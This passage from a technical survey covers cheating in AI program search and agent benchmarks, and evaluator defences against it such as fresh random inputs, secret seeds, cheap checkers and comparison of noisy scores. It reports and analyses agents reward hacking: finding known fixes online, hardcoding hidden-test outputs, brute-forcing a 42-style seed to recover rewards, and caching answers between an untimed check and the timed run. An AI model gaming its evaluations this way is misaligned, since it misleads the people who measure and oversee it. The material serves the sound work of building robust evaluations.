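Most measured leaks are of finished solutions. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* reports an audit by Cursor, a company that makes coding tools. An auditing agent read 731 runs by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 Max on SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench Verified. In 63% of the successful runs, the model had found the known repair instead of working it out. It found the repair on the public web in 57% of all runs and in the project's history in 9%. Tests leaked much less often, but one agent obtained hidden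 test files and hardcoded the error message they expected.

Cursor then removed the project history and blocked most internet access. Opus 4.8 Max's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and that of Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. If 63% of Opus's successes used a known repair, as the audit suggests, that is about 55% of all its runs, but its score fell by only 14 percentage points. Opus could apparently have solved most of those problems without looking up the answer, so how often an agent uses a leak is a poor guide to how much the leak raises its score.

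An evaluator that was safe with one proposer may not be safe with the next. The same restrictions lowered the older Claude Opus 4.6's score by less than one point, and Jain found generally smaller effects on OpenAI's models than on the newest Claude models. A model also tried to find the answer more often when the prompt told it to keep working without stopping, which is close to what a proposer has to do in a search loop.

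Task descriptions can leak solutions too. According to *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), a 2024 study by Aleithan and colleagues checked one agent's apparent successes on SWE-bench and found that 32.67% involved a leaked solution and another 31.08% passed only because the tests were weak. Excluding these cases lowered the agent's success rate from 12.47% to 3.97%. The figures apply to one agent with one model, so they do not show how common such leaks are elsewhere. Mohl and colleagues also found bug reports in SWE-bench Verified that spelled out the repair. Blocking the internet cannot prevent this kind of leak, because the model has to read the report to do the task.

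Sometimes the files an agent needs for its work contain the answer. Several CORE-Bench tasks ask for a detail of a graph, such as the label of the orange line, which the agent is supposed to find by running a paper's code. Mohl and colleagues found that the label was often written in the plotting script. GPT-5.4 read it there and skipped the computation.

Isolation does not help if the model learned the answer in training. In a security benchmark, Mohl and colleagues saw Claude Opus 4.6 use a secret key that was not in the task or in the output of its tools. The model had probably memorised the key from public code. The human grader was unsure whether to count this as a leak or as legitimate use of public knowledge. For a published test set, the only dependable solution is to write new tests that the model cannot have seen.

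Audits across many benchmarks suggest that the problem is widespread but uneven. Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, audited 2,385 runs on 15 benchmarks. They separate three steps that are easy to run together: the benchmark exposes something useful, the agent uses it, and the score rises as a result. An agent might open a file of answers and then ignore it, in which case its score is still sound. To measure the third step, they subtract the score without the shortcut from the score with it:

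*G* = *S*<sub>exploit</sub> − *S*<sub>intended</sub>

They found evidence of exposure and exploitation in 67.0% of runs on Frontier Science, an OpenAI benchmark, and in 66.7% of the tasks in AutoLab. These figures cover only two of the 15 benchmarks. Where they had a suitable comparison, *G* lay between 0.45 and 1.00. In an AutoLab task that required finding an efficient sorting procedure, the agent submitted a published optimum and received full credit. The procedure was correct, so the score again misrepresented the agent's ability but not the program's quality.

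### Checking for leaks

Benchmark builders increasingly look for leaks before or after each run. *AppSci-Bench* (2026) describes a program that searches everything an agent can see, including its files and the record of its exchanges with the model, for suspicious phrases. The program raised 348 alarms over seven tasks, and a human reader dismissed them all. For example, agents had used "ground truth" to describe test cases they invented themselves. The search is deliberately oversensitive, so it is useful only if someone has time to read the results.

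*UserSWE* (2026) checks each run against a 13-item list that includes leaked tests, descriptions that reveal too much, answers found online and repairs found in the project's history, each as a separate item. An auditing agent fills in the checklist, and people spend about a day per batch reading runs and adding rules for new problems. *Leaderboard integrity update* introduced a simpler policy for Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks. Anyone who submits results must supply a full record of every passing run, and a run that used a loophole, most often a solution from the internet, scores zero.

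Automatic auditors miss many cases. When Mohl and colleagues compared two language models with human graders, GPT-5.4 detected 70% of the cases in which an agent had access to the answer, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 detected 42%. When a flag from either model was enough to mark a run as suspicious, detection rose to 75%, but a fifth of the clean runs were marked too. Zhong and colleagues' monitors caught 86–89% of known shortcuts in contest problems, but only 42–65% in larger bug-fixing tasks. Removing the leak is therefore safer than relying on catching the agents that use it.

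Removing the leaks does not stop agents from looking for them. Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, gave models unseen problems in an environment where the answers could not leak, and nearly every model still looked for the answers, mostly on the hardest problems. Zhong and colleagues instead found more shortcuts on impossible versions of easier bugs, but their tasks were different. An honest solution to an impossible task fails however easy the original bug was, and on an easy bug the model soon has only the altered test left to pass. Gui argues that models learned to look for answers by training in environments that leaked them. That is plausible, but it cannot be established from the behaviour alone.

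In a program search, one successful attempt to get a test answer can affect later candidates, which may build on the leaked answer even after someone has closed the leak.

### What the selection score gives away

Even when the tests are kept secret, scores can reveal information about them, because the search has to learn which candidates did better. Suppose the hidden tests for a graphics program use grids of 32, 64 and 128 points, and the proposer receives only an overall speed score. The proposer adds a fast method for sizes that are powers of two, and the score rises, so some of the hidden grids must have such sizes. It then restricts the fast method to sizes below 200, and the score stays the same, which suggests that the tests include no larger power of two. A few more rounds can produce a program fitted to the hidden sizes, even though nobody disclosed them.

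Selection alone can fit programs to the tests, as it did with GenProg's patches, even if the proposer doesn't reason this way or see the score. A capable agent can extract the information more deliberately. Shao and colleagues cite a report from EdgeBench, another agent benchmark, that agents reconstructed hidden targets from the feedback on their submissions.

The score leaks more information about the hidden tests as the number of evaluations grows and the feedback becomes more detailed. An evaluator can reduce this leakage by returning a single rounded score instead of a result for each test, or by limiting the number of submissions. Both measures make the search less efficient, because an honest proposer uses the same feedback to find its mistakes.

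## Generating new test inputs at every evaluation

Scores leak information about a hidden test set because every round uses the same tests. An evaluator can prevent this by drawing new inputs for each evaluation. A stored answer to an earlier input is then almost useless, because that input is unlikely to come up again.

### The procedure

A fresh-instance evaluator needs a generator, which turns a random seed into test inputs, and an oracle that can judge the outputs even though nobody has seen the inputs before. One evaluation goes like this:

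1. Freeze the candidate, so that nobody can change its code once the inputs exist.
2. Draw a new seed from a source that the candidate cannot read or guess.
3. Generate *n* inputs from the seed. Vary everything that will vary in use, including sizes and settings.
4. Run the candidate on a copy of each input, in a separate process that has no access to the seed or the oracle.
5. Judge each output with the oracle, using the evaluator's own copy of the input.
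6. Return the score and discard the inputs.

The candidate program gets a copy of the input because it could overwrite the original. A sorting program that replaced ten numbers with zeros and returned ten zeros would pass an oracle that checked the output only against the altered list.

If the oracle is a reference program, it should run after the candidate. Otherwise its answer may still be in memory when the candidate starts, and a candidate that does nothing can pass if the system assigns its output the same block of memory. *CANN Bench* (Gao, Pan and colleagues, 2026) lists this among the known exploits of KernelBench, a public collection of kernel-writing tasks.

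Fresh inputs also allow better feedback than a fixed hidden set. The evaluator can show the proposer which inputs its program failed on, which helps it fix real bugs. If the proposer hardcodes an output for one of those inputs, that special case will almost never apply again. Researchers can still reproduce a surprising score if the evaluator logs each seed in a place the proposer cannot read.

However, the evaluator has to judge new outputs every time, and candidates are harder to compare because their scores depend partly on which inputs were drawn.

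### Why a lookup table fails

Suppose a program is right on a fraction *q* of the inputs, weighting each input by how often the generator produces it. The program passes one fresh test with probability *q*. The draws are independent, so it passes all *n* tests with probability *q*ⁿ.

If the generator chooses among *M* equally likely inputs, a table that stores correct answers for *k* of them and is wrong on the rest passes a fresh test with probability *q* = *k*/*M*. With a fixed set of 20 tests, the table needs only 20 stored answers to pass every test. To have an even chance of passing 20 fresh tests, it would have to cover 96.6% of all possible inputs, since 0.966²⁰ ≈ 0.5.

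If the task is to sort ten integers, each drawn at random from 0 to 999, there are 1,000¹⁰ = 10³⁰ possible input lists. A table that stores the answers for 1,000 of these lists passes a single test with probability 10³/10³⁰ = 10⁻²⁷. Even if a search tried a billion such tables, the chance that any of them passed one test would be at most 10⁻¹⁸. A table could also ignore the order of the input, so that one entry covered all 3,628,800 arrangements of the same ten numbers. That would raise the chance for 1,000 entries to about 4 × 10⁻²¹, which is still negligible.

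The hardcoded prime function from earlier stores three answers and returns 2 for everything else. If the evaluator draws *n* from 1 to 1,000, the function is right for four values and has a 0.4% chance of passing a test. But a table of the first 1,000 primes passes every test. Fresh inputs rule out lookup tables only when there are far more possible inputs than a program can store.

The calculation also assumes that the table was complete before the evaluator drew the inputs, so it does not apply to a program that can add entries during the evaluation.

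### Errors that random tests miss

Fresh inputs are much less effective against a program that is almost right. A program that is wrong on 1% of inputs passes 300 tests with probability 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 4.9%. That may be acceptable for a single program, but if a search produces 10,000 such programs, about 490 will pass all 300 tests.

To find out how many tests a search needs, let *N* be the number of faulty candidates and *ε* the share of inputs on which each one is wrong. On average, *N*(1 − *ε*)ⁿ of them pass *n* tests. The chance that at least one passes cannot be greater than this average, so it stays below a chosen limit *α* if

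*n* ≥ ln(*N*/*α*) / −ln(1 − *ε*)

With 10,000 candidates, a 1% error rate and a limit of 5%, this gives 12.206 / 0.01005, or 1,215 tests for each candidate. The number of tests depends heavily on the error rate:

| Share of inputs on which each candidate is wrong | Chance of passing 300 tests | Expected passes among 10,000 candidates | Tests needed to keep the chance of any pass below 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
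| 10% | about 2 in 100 trillion | almost none | 116 |
| 1% | 4.9% | 490 | 1,215 |
| 0.1% | 74% | 7,407 | 12,200 |

The number of candidates matters much less. At the 1% error rate, going from 10,000 faulty candidates to a million would raise the number of tests needed for each by little more than a third, to 1,673. The evaluator can also save computation by running a few dozen tests on every candidate and the full number only on those that pass and would otherwise become the incumbent.

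A search that rewards speed can realistically produce many almost-right candidates, because leaving out the code for a rare case often makes a program faster. Some rare cases practically never appear in random data. For example, the Gemini kernel that divided by √32 fails when one of its input vectors is zero, and a generator that draws every number at random is very unlikely to produce such a vector. More tests from the same generator would not help, so someone has to add that case on purpose.

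A program that does not compute the answer may also be right by luck. The formula *q* = *k*/*M* assumes that the table is always wrong on inputs it does not contain, which is reasonable for sorting but not for questions with only two answers. Suppose the task is to decide whether a random number up to ten million is prime. Only 6.6% of these numbers are prime, so a program that always answers "no" is right 93.4% of the time. It passes all of 20 tests with probability 25% and all of 100 tests with probability 0.1%. If the score is the share of tests passed, it scores about 93% on average. The generator should therefore produce primes and non-primes about equally often.

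GenProg's bad patch for the median of three numbers would have been much easier to catch. Its rule returns the third number whenever the second is smaller than the first. A program that applies this rule first is wrong on a third of random triples and has a 1.7% chance of passing ten fresh tests.

### Judging outputs without stored answers

When the inputs are new, nobody has written down the right outputs. The simplest oracle is a trusted program that solves the same problem more slowly. *HPCAgent-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that speed up scientific code, uses reference programs written with NumPy, a standard Python library for numerical work. A floating-point output *x* has to satisfy

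|*x* − *x*<sub>ref</sub>| ≤ *a* + *r*|*x*<sub>ref</sub>|

for every element, where *a* and *r* are tolerances fixed for each number format.

A reference can be slow and precise because its speed doesn't affect the score. Gao and colleagues run theirs in 64-bit arithmetic by default, even when the candidate uses 16-bit numbers, so that the reference adds almost no rounding error. The error tolerance still needs care. In *Kernel Contracts*, Veit (2026) derives it from the number format and the operation. Veit advises against copying it from the measured error of an existing program, because the test would then show only whether the candidate is as accurate as that program.

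A reference program can have bugs of its own, and the evaluator will reject a correct candidate wherever the reference is wrong. For many problems, the evaluator can instead check the candidate's answer directly, which is easier than computing one. To check a sorted list, it can confirm that the numbers are in ascending order and that they are the same numbers as in the input. Both checks are necessary, because a program that always outputs ten zeros would pass the first.

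A checker also works for problems with several correct answers. An eigendecomposition describes a symmetric matrix *A* by a set of directions, the columns of a matrix *Q*, and the amount by which *A* stretches each direction. Reversing a direction gives an equally correct answer, so two correct programs can return different matrices. A graphics-programming contest in 2026 avoided this problem by checking that *AQ* = *QL*, *A* = *QLQ*ᵀ and *Q*ᵀ*Q* = *I*, where *L* is the diagonal matrix of the stretching amounts.

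#### Freivalds' test

The best-known example of a cheap checker is a test for matrix multiplication that the computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds devised in the 1970s. Suppose a program receives two *n* × *n* matrices *A* and *B* and returns *C*, which should be their product. The standard way to compute *AB* takes about *n*³ multiplications. Freivalds' test checks *C* without computing *AB*:

1. Draw a vector *r* of *n* random zeros and ones.
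2. Multiply *B* by *r*, then multiply *A* by the result.
3. Multiply *C* by *r*.
4. Reject *C* if the two results differ.

If *C* is correct, the results always agree. If it is wrong, the matrix *D* = *AB* − *C* has a non-zero entry, say in row *i* and column *j*. The test misses the error only if every entry of *Dr* is zero. With the other entries of *r* held fixed, changing *r*ⱼ from 0 to 1 changes the *i*-th entry of *Dr* by that non-zero amount, so the *i*-th entry can be zero for at most one of the two choices. The test therefore misses a wrong matrix at most half the time. After *k* repetitions with new vectors, the chance of missing it is at most 2⁻ᵏ, or about one in a thousand for *k* = 10.

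For example, let *A* have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and *B* the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The product has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but the program returns 51 in place of 50. With *r* = (1, 1), the two results are (41, 93) and (41, 94), so the test catches the error. With *r* = (1, 0), both are (19, 43), because the second column, which contains the error, is multiplied by zero. The test catches this error exactly when the second entry of *r* is 1.

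Each repetition takes about 3*n*² multiplications, so ten repetitions on matrices with 16,384 rows need about 0.2% of the arithmetic in the full product. Graphics processors handle such thin multiplications less efficiently than large square ones, so the time saved is smaller. Veit combined ten vectors into one narrow matrix and measured how long the check took as a share of the time for the multiplication itself:

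| Rows in each matrix | Apple M5 | AMD MI300X | NVIDIA H100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 27.8% | 330% | 185% |
| 4,096 | 5.3% | 14.3% | 8.1% |
| 16,384 | 0.92% | 1.25% | 1.06% |
| 32,768 | not measured | 0.59% | 0.48% |

On small matrices, the two server chips would have finished sooner by simply multiplying again. On large ones, the check costs almost nothing.

Rounding errors weaken the guarantee. The outputs of two correct programs may differ in the last digits, so the test has to allow a tolerance, and it cannot detect errors smaller than that. Veit changed a single entry of a correct product and ran 40 checks for each size of error on each chip. The test never caught errors of half the tolerance threshold or less, and it always caught errors of at least 1.5 times the threshold. Repeating the test does not help it detect the small errors, so the bound of 2⁻ᵏ applies only to errors large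 enough to distinguish from rounding.

The random vector must be kept as secret as the seed. Suppose a program has access to *r* in advance and the first entry of *r* is 1. The program can quickly compute *A*(*Br*), put the result in the first column of *C* and fill the rest with zeros. This matrix is wrong, but it passes the test because *Cr* equals *A*(*Br*). The evaluator should therefore draw *r* only after the program has returned its answer.

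#### Relations between outputs

Sometimes there is neither a reference program nor a way to check a single answer, but the outputs for two related inputs must obey a known rule, called a metamorphic relation. For example, the softmax function turns a list of numbers into positive shares that add up to 1, and adding the same constant to every number leaves the shares unchanged. An evaluator can run a candidate on a random list and on a shifted copy of it, then compare the outputs. Veit points out that this relation is exact only in theory. In floating-point arithmetic, the evaluator has to specify a tolerance, or it will reject correct programs for harmless rounding differences.

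Relations are weak oracles on their own. A program that ignores its input and always returns equal shares passes the softmax test. Random inputs do not expose it, because it satisfies the relation on every input. Testing several relations together, plus a few cases with known answers, rejects more such programs.

### Contests and benchmarks that generate their inputs

Programming contests have used generated inputs for years. *ALE-Bench* (Imajuku, Horie and colleagues, 2025) turned 40 past contests from the Japanese company AtCoder into a benchmark for AI systems. The problems have no known best answer, so a program scores each solution. In one problem, a courier has to choose 50 of 1,000 delivery orders and find a short route. The generator places the restaurants and customers at random on a grid, redrawing any pair less than 100 steps apart. The scorer can grade a route without knowing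 the shortest one, because it only checks that the route is valid and measures its length.

A single random seed determines each input, and contestants can generate as many practice cases as they like. Imajuku and colleagues still kept both official test sets fixed. An AI system can run its program repeatedly on 50 public cases, then submits one final program for a single evaluation on hidden cases. In the full version, these are the same hidden cases that ranked the human contestants. Reusing them makes the comparison with people fair, but the tests are therefore held-out rather than freshly generated. The researchers' search system, ALE-Agent, also chose among its candidates by their results on a fixed set of 50 cases, although it could have generated new ones.

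*HPCAgent-Bench* generates test inputs from two secret seeds. An agent can request scores on inputs from the first seed while it works, and the final grade uses inputs from the second. The seeds determine the sizes of the arrays and their contents, which alternate between three statistical distributions. A program therefore gains little from a fast path for one size, although it can still exploit the range from which the sizes are drawn.

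GPU MODE, a community of programmers who write code for graphics processors, runs contests that are more open. Its platform received over 25,000 submissions in two competitions, according to *KernelBot*, a paper on the platform's design. The organiser of a contest supplies an input generator, a reference kernel and a function that compares the reference kernel's output with the contestant's, according to GPU MODE's guide *Creating a Python Leaderboard*. The generator takes a size and a seed, and the guide's example lists both in the task file, starting with size 128 and seed 5236. Contestants can read the whole evaluation code, as GPU MODE's *Submitting to Python Leaderboards* notes. Anyone can therefore reproduce the inputs of a task set up this way, so they are a fixed, visible test set even though they look random.

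Keeping the seeds secret is not enough if a program receives the same input twice. In *The 1.2 ms Eigensolver That Never Ran*, the AI agent Twinkle describes exploiting this in GPU MODE's eigendecomposition contest in July 2026. The evaluator first ran each submission untimed to check its answers, then timed it on the same inputs in the same process. Twinkle's program solved each matrix during the untimed run and stored the answer under a short key computed from the matrix's shape and 256 of its entries. During the timed run, it used the key to look up the answer instead of solving the matrix again.

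The program averaged 1.2 milliseconds, against 7.1 for second place and 29.9 for Twinkle's best legitimate solver. Every answer was correct, so a better oracle would have made no difference. The program had filled its table after the evaluator drew the inputs, which is the case the *q*ⁿ calculation excludes. Strictly speaking, this was reward hacking and not hardcoding, since a general method had produced every stored answer, but the remedy is the same. Twinkle recommends a new input for every timed call, and a new process for each call where stronger isolation justifies the overhead. If users do send the same matrix repeatedly, storing answers is a sensible optimisation, and the contest could publish separate times for new and repeated inputs.

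GPU MODE had fixed the same flaw in another task three months earlier. *Fix Princeton cross-entropy replay exploit via phase-specific inputs* (Ammaar-Alam, 2026) gave that task's evaluator private seeds for each run and different inputs for the warm-up and for each kind of timing. In the timing that decides the ranking, each repetition also gets its own inputs. The baseline program receives the same inputs as the submission to keep the comparison fair. The evaluator generates the data outside the timed period, so this does not affect the result. The fix covered only that task, and the eigendecomposition contest still reused its inputs.

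Gao and colleagues built a similar defence into their benchmark of code for Huawei's AI chips. If a program passes a test, the evaluator can generate a second batch of inputs, shift every floating-point number by 0.01 in case the generator has reused its seed, and test the program again. This exposes a program that returns its first output regardless of the new data. It would not expose a program like Twinkle's, which computes a correct answer for each new matrix and saves time only on repeated ones. The second batch is optional and is not part of the default scoring.

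### How much hardcoding falls in practice

Fresh inputs have less support from measurements than from mathematics. The largest count of cheating before and after a change comes from GPU MODE's contests, but it concerns a different defence. In *We Let Agents Compete and They Tried to Cheat. KernelGuard*, Baslak, Schultheis and colleagues followed three competitions for 32 days and about 183,000 submissions. The share of hacked submissions fell from 3.45% to 0.37% after they introduced KernelGuard, which combines rules that look for suspicious code, checks for physically impossible speeds, and a language model that inspects submissions. The study also compares different periods, without a group of contestants who continued under the old system.

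*The Correctness Illusion in LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* (2026) comes closer to testing the inputs themselves. The study used 24 small programs, 15 of them correct and nine with planted errors of the kind language models make when writing kernels. Existing benchmarks check each kernel with one fixed shape, number format and tolerance. Random tests against high-precision references identified planted errors on several types of graphics processor. The planted errors were ordinary mistakes, and a program built to recognise its tests may behave differently.

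The best indication of how fresh inputs would affect outright lookup tables comes from Codex, which replaced its C compiler with a table that failed every held-out test. If the evaluator had generated new C programs in every round, the table would have scored close to zero as soon as it appeared, and the search would have kept the real compiler. There is no measurement of how often searches produce subtler shortcuts once lookup tables stop working.

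### When fresh inputs fail

The seed must be impossible to guess. Shao and colleagues describe a task from MLS-Bench, a benchmark of machine-learning research, in which a program repeatedly chooses among options with unknown rewards and must learn which are good by trying them. The evaluator passed its seed as a visible command-line setting. One agent wrote the seed, 42, into its program. Another had its program try about 200,000 seeds until one reproduced the first round's data to within 10⁻¹². With the right seed, the program could rebuild the generator, find the hidden rewards and choose the best option every time. Its score rose from the roughly 0.4 achieved by a legitimate method to a perfect 1.0.

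Shao and colleagues recommend drawing seeds from a cryptographic source with too many possible values for a program to try them all. A 32-bit seed has about 4.3 billion possible values, which a program testing a million per second can exhaust in 72 minutes. A seed based on the time in milliseconds is worse, with only 60,000 possible values in any minute. Trying every 128-bit seed would take about 10²² years at a billion attempts per second, if the generator uses all 128 bits.

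The number of seeds also limits the number of different tests. There are 10³⁰ ways to choose ten integers from 0 to 999, but a generator with a 32-bit seed can start from at most 4.3 billion of them. A table of 1,000 entries could not cover that many, but a program could easily memorise the tests from a generator with only a few thousand seeds.

A program gains most from reconstructing the test generator when the generator uses information that the program is supposed to work out. A sorting program already receives the whole list, so recovering the seed doesn't help it. In the rewards task, however, the seed revealed the answer. The same danger arises when a generator starts from the solution, for instance by multiplying two random primes and asking the program to factor the product. A program that recovers the seed can regenerate the primes without factoring.

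Even a perfectly random seed helps little if the generator can produce only a few different inputs. Suppose there are 100 possible inputs, each evaluation draws 20 of them with repetition, and the proposer sees every failed case. After about 26 evaluations on average, every input will have appeared, and the proposer can store all 100 answers. A generator may also vary one part of the input widely and another part very little. If it fills grids of a few fixed sizes with random numbers, a program can't rely on a table of stored outputs, but it can still use a fast path written for those sizes.

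Finally, the program must not be able to reach the oracle. Fresh C programs would have exposed Codex's table, but they would not have caught a "compiler" that passed each new program to the copy of GCC on the same machine and returned the result. It would have been right on almost every input without containing a compiler of its own. No choice of inputs can distinguish a program that solves the problem from one that calls the reference implementation, so the evaluator has to remove tools like GCC from the environment where the candidate runs.

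## Comparing candidates when the test inputs change

If a search draws fresh inputs for every candidate, it may test one route-planning program on 25 easy maps and another on 25 hard ones, so the worse program may score higher. A search that keeps the highest-scoring programs will then keep some only because they were tested on easy maps.

The problem affects graded scores, such as speed, solution quality or the share of tests passed. If the evaluator checks only whether a program passes every test, a fully correct program will pass whichever inputs are drawn.

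### Shared and independent inputs

Suppose a program's results vary from one input to another with a standard deviation of *s*. Its average over *n* random inputs then has a standard error of *s*/√*n*. If two programs have the same spread and each gets its own inputs, the difference between their scores has the variance

Var(independent) = 2*s*²/*n*

If both programs run on the same inputs, a hard input lowers both scores and some of the luck cancels out:

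Var(shared) = 2*s*²(1 − *ρ*)/*n*

Here *ρ* is the correlation between the two programs' results across inputs. It tends to be high in a search because many candidates are revisions of the same program.

For example, suppose *s* is 10 points, *n* is 25, *ρ* is 0.9, and one program is truly better by one point. The standard deviation of the difference between their mean scores is 2.8 points on independent inputs and 0.9 on shared ones. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the worse program scores higher 36% of the time on independent inputs and 13% on shared ones. An equally reliable comparison would need ten times as many inputs if they were independent.

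When two programs run on the same pass-or-fail tests, the noise in their comparison comes only from tests that one passes and the other fails. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give the variance of the measured difference as (*q* − Δ²)/*n*, where *q* is the share of such tests, Δ is the true difference in pass rates and *n* is the number of tests. If two programs disagree on 10% of tests and their true pass rates differ by two points, the standard deviation is 7.9 points with 16 tests and 2.0 with 256, so a search with 16 tests can barely detect the improvement.

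### The best of many noisy scores

Noise does more damage when a search picks the best of many scores. If *T* programs are equally good and each gets its own inputs, the highest score exceeds the true quality by approximately

(*s*/√*n*) · √(2 ln *T*)

With *s* = 10 and *n* = 25 as before, *s*/√*n* is 2 points:

| Number of candidates | Inflation by the formula | Exact average for normal errors |
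|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.3 points | 3.1 points |
| 100 | 6.1 points | 5.0 points |
| 1,000 | 7.4 points | 6.5 points |
| 10,000 | 8.6 points | 7.7 points |

The formula overestimates inflation when *T* is small. For four candidates it gives 1.67 standard errors, while the exact figure is 1.03, as Hu and Tang point out. Inflation grows slowly with the number of candidates, and using four times as many inputs halves it. Testing all candidates on the same inputs multiplies it by √(1 − *ρ*), which in this example reduces the inflation for 1,000 candidates from 6.5 points to about 2.

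Real candidates differ in quality, so the winner is usually better and luckier than average. If the candidates' true quality varies as much as the noise in their scores, about half of the winner's lead over the average candidate is real. The search still makes progress, but more slowly than its scores suggest.

The search can also make a program worse. Hu and Tang studied loops in which language models rewrote their own instructions, and found that after the first rewrite only 4–39% of proposals were improvements, depending on the setting. If every revision makes a program worse by one standard deviation of the measured difference, a revision will still look better on fresh inputs 16% of the time. In the example, where the standard deviation is 0.9 points, a search that accepts every apparent gain would record about 16 improvements in 100 rounds while the program actually lost about 14 points.

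In practice, some candidates do win by luck. *Feedback Over Form* (2026) evolved arrangements of small language models for writing code. It tested them on 25 problems per generation, so one lucky answer raised a score by four percentage points. When the researchers averaged five runs, scores fell by 5–7%, and the best arrangement did not come from the search with the highest original score.

*Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026) gives more ambiguous evidence from a search for intrinsic rewards, the internal signals that guide a learning agent. All three finalists from an evolutionary method scored lower when the researchers replaced the three random seeds per task with ten new ones. But all three finalists from a random search scored higher, which selection noise alone does not explain. The new seeds may have suited some candidates better than others.

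### Four seed schedules

A search can limit this noise by controlling when the seed changes and which candidates share it.

| Schedule | Which scores are comparable | What the search gives up |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed seed throughout | All of them | Protection against programs that fit those inputs |
| A new seed for each generation, shared by all its candidates | Those within one generation | Use of scores from earlier generations |
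| A new seed for each candidate | None without extra noise | Precision, because luck no longer cancels out |
| A new seed at intervals, with the incumbent re-scored at each change | The incumbent and its current challengers | Computing time for repeat evaluations |

Using a new seed for each candidate is the easiest schedule to add to an existing search, but an incumbent that scored above its true quality can then block better programs. Suppose the incumbent's true quality is 70 but its stored score is 76. A challenger with a true quality of 73 and a standard error of 2 has a 7% chance of beating that score. If the evaluator ran both programs on the same 25 new inputs, the challenger would win more than 99% of the time.

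Re-scoring the incumbent is often worthwhile even when the number of program runs per round is fixed. Suppose a search has *n* runs per round. If it uses them all on the challenger and relies on the incumbent's stored score, the estimated difference between the two has a variance of 2*s*²/*n*. If it runs both programs on the same *n*/2 inputs, the variance is 4*s*²(1 − *ρ*)/*n*. The second option is more precise whenever *ρ* is above 0.5, and it also removes the bias in the stored score.

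The number of extra evaluations depends on how often the seed changes. With one challenger per round, re-scoring the incumbent every round doubles the total, while re-scoring it every 20 rounds adds only 5%. But the inputs stay fixed between changes, so the search may build on hardcoded answers for up to 20 rounds before the next change exposes them. A search that stores many programs, as FunSearch does, has to re-score all those still being compared.

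### The disagreement over fixed seeds

Google Cloud's *Reward hacking prevention*, a guide for AlphaEvolve users, recommends the first schedule, with deterministic evaluation using fixed random seeds, followed by a check of the winners on held-out data. Fixed seeds stop a program from winning because it happened to get easier inputs, but they don't prevent hardcoding during the search. The held-out check can reveal hardcoding only after the search has used its budget.

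The guide adds some safeguards that take less effort. One is to keep the scoring code in a file that the language model has no access to. Another is to run each program twice on the same input and reject it if the outputs differ, which catches programs that rely on random choices. A lookup table passes this check because it returns the same answer both times. The guide also treats a run of a few microseconds as a sign of hardcoding, although a good program may be just as fast on a small input.

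*AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) provides the best experimental support for a fixed test set. Its agents searched for machine-learning programs that would do well in 30 past data-science competitions. When the agents chose their own validation data and reported their own scores, the average program beat about 57% of human entries after 24 hours and did no better after 72 hours. When the evaluator instead scored every candidate on the same hidden data and chose the final program on a separate set, the figure rose from 72% at 24 hours to 76% at 72 hours.

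Hambardzumyan and colleagues conclude that lucky data splits and faulty scores, not memorised data, caused the decline that earlier studies called overfitting. In support, they found that choosing the final program on the search data worked almost as well as choosing it on the separate set. But some agents had written faulty evaluation code that gave perfect scores, and the new protocol also stopped agents from doing their own scoring. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much of the improvement came from keeping the data fixed.

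*Reshuffling Resampling Splits Can Improve Generalization of Hyperparameter Optimization* (2024) found contrary evidence in hyperparameter tuning, the search for good settings of a learning algorithm. Using a new split of the data for every configuration often gave final models that did better on unseen data, even though it makes individual comparisons noisier. The benefit was largest when each configuration had only one validation set. A long search can fit its settings to the peculiarities of a fixed split, but new splits change those peculiarities for each configuration.

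Hu and Tang used new test items in every generation in one setting, with three runs, and saw no improvement in the final result. The experiment is too small to settle whether new items help.

An evaluator can combine the two approaches by checking correctness on fresh inputs and measuring speed or solution quality on inputs that all current candidates share. The fresh inputs add no noise for correct programs, which pass on any input. The AlphaEvolve work on attention code used randomised inputs to check correctness, so the guide's advice does not describe all of Google's practice.

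### Changing the training cases in genetic programming

Researchers in genetic programming have varied the test cases between generations since the 1990s, at first to save computing time. *Using Genetic Programming to Model Software* (2013) reports that drawing a new random sample each generation also helped programs generalise. In *Experiments on Controlling Overfitting in Genetic Programming* (2011), Gonçalves and Silva found that the settings that varied the cases most between generations significantly reduced overfitting on a small artificial problem. In *Random Sampling Technique for Overfitting Control in Genetic Programming* (2012), they and their colleagues reported less overfitting on three real datasets and better results on unseen cases in two of them.

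The fullest account is Gonçalves's thesis, *An Exploration of Generalization and Overfitting in Genetic Programming* (2016). The evolved programs were formulas that predicted a property of a drug, such as its toxicity, from its molecular structure. Each generation re-scored the whole population on a new random subset of the training molecules. The smallest subsets gave the best predictions for unseen molecules. Formulas evolved with 5% of the training data per generation were significantly better than those from standard genetic programming on all three datasets, and those evolved with a single molecule per generation were significantly better on two. With half the data or more, the formulas overfitted much as they did with all of it.

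Small subsets might only delay overfitting, because the search uses less data in the same number of generations. To test this, Gonçalves gave each generation a 50% or 75% chance of using one molecule and otherwise used them all. Gonçalves then extended the runs from 200 generations to 400 or 800, so that they used the full training set about as often as a standard run. The extended runs still beat the standard method in five of six comparisons.

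Žegklitz and Pošík (2015) got the opposite result in *Model Selection and Overfitting in Genetic Programming*. On all six of their datasets, using all the training data in every generation was the best method or statistically tied for best. On breast cancer diagnosis, using all the data gave a median error of 7.6% on unseen cases, compared with 31% for using a single new case per generation. The datasets probably explain much of the difference. The drug data had 241 to 627 attributes per molecule and at most 359 molecules, which makes overfitting easy. The breast cancer data had 30 attributes and 569 cases, and standard genetic programming hardly overfitted it, so using new cases in each generation added noise without preventing much overfitting.

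A second line of work combined changing test cases with lexicase selection, which chooses each parent by considering the cases one at a time in random order and keeping only the programs that do best on each. *The Environmental Discontinuity Hypothesis for Down-Sampled Lexicase Selection* (2022) describes the down-sampled version, which draws a random subset of the cases once per generation and uses it for every selection in that generation (the second schedule in the table above).

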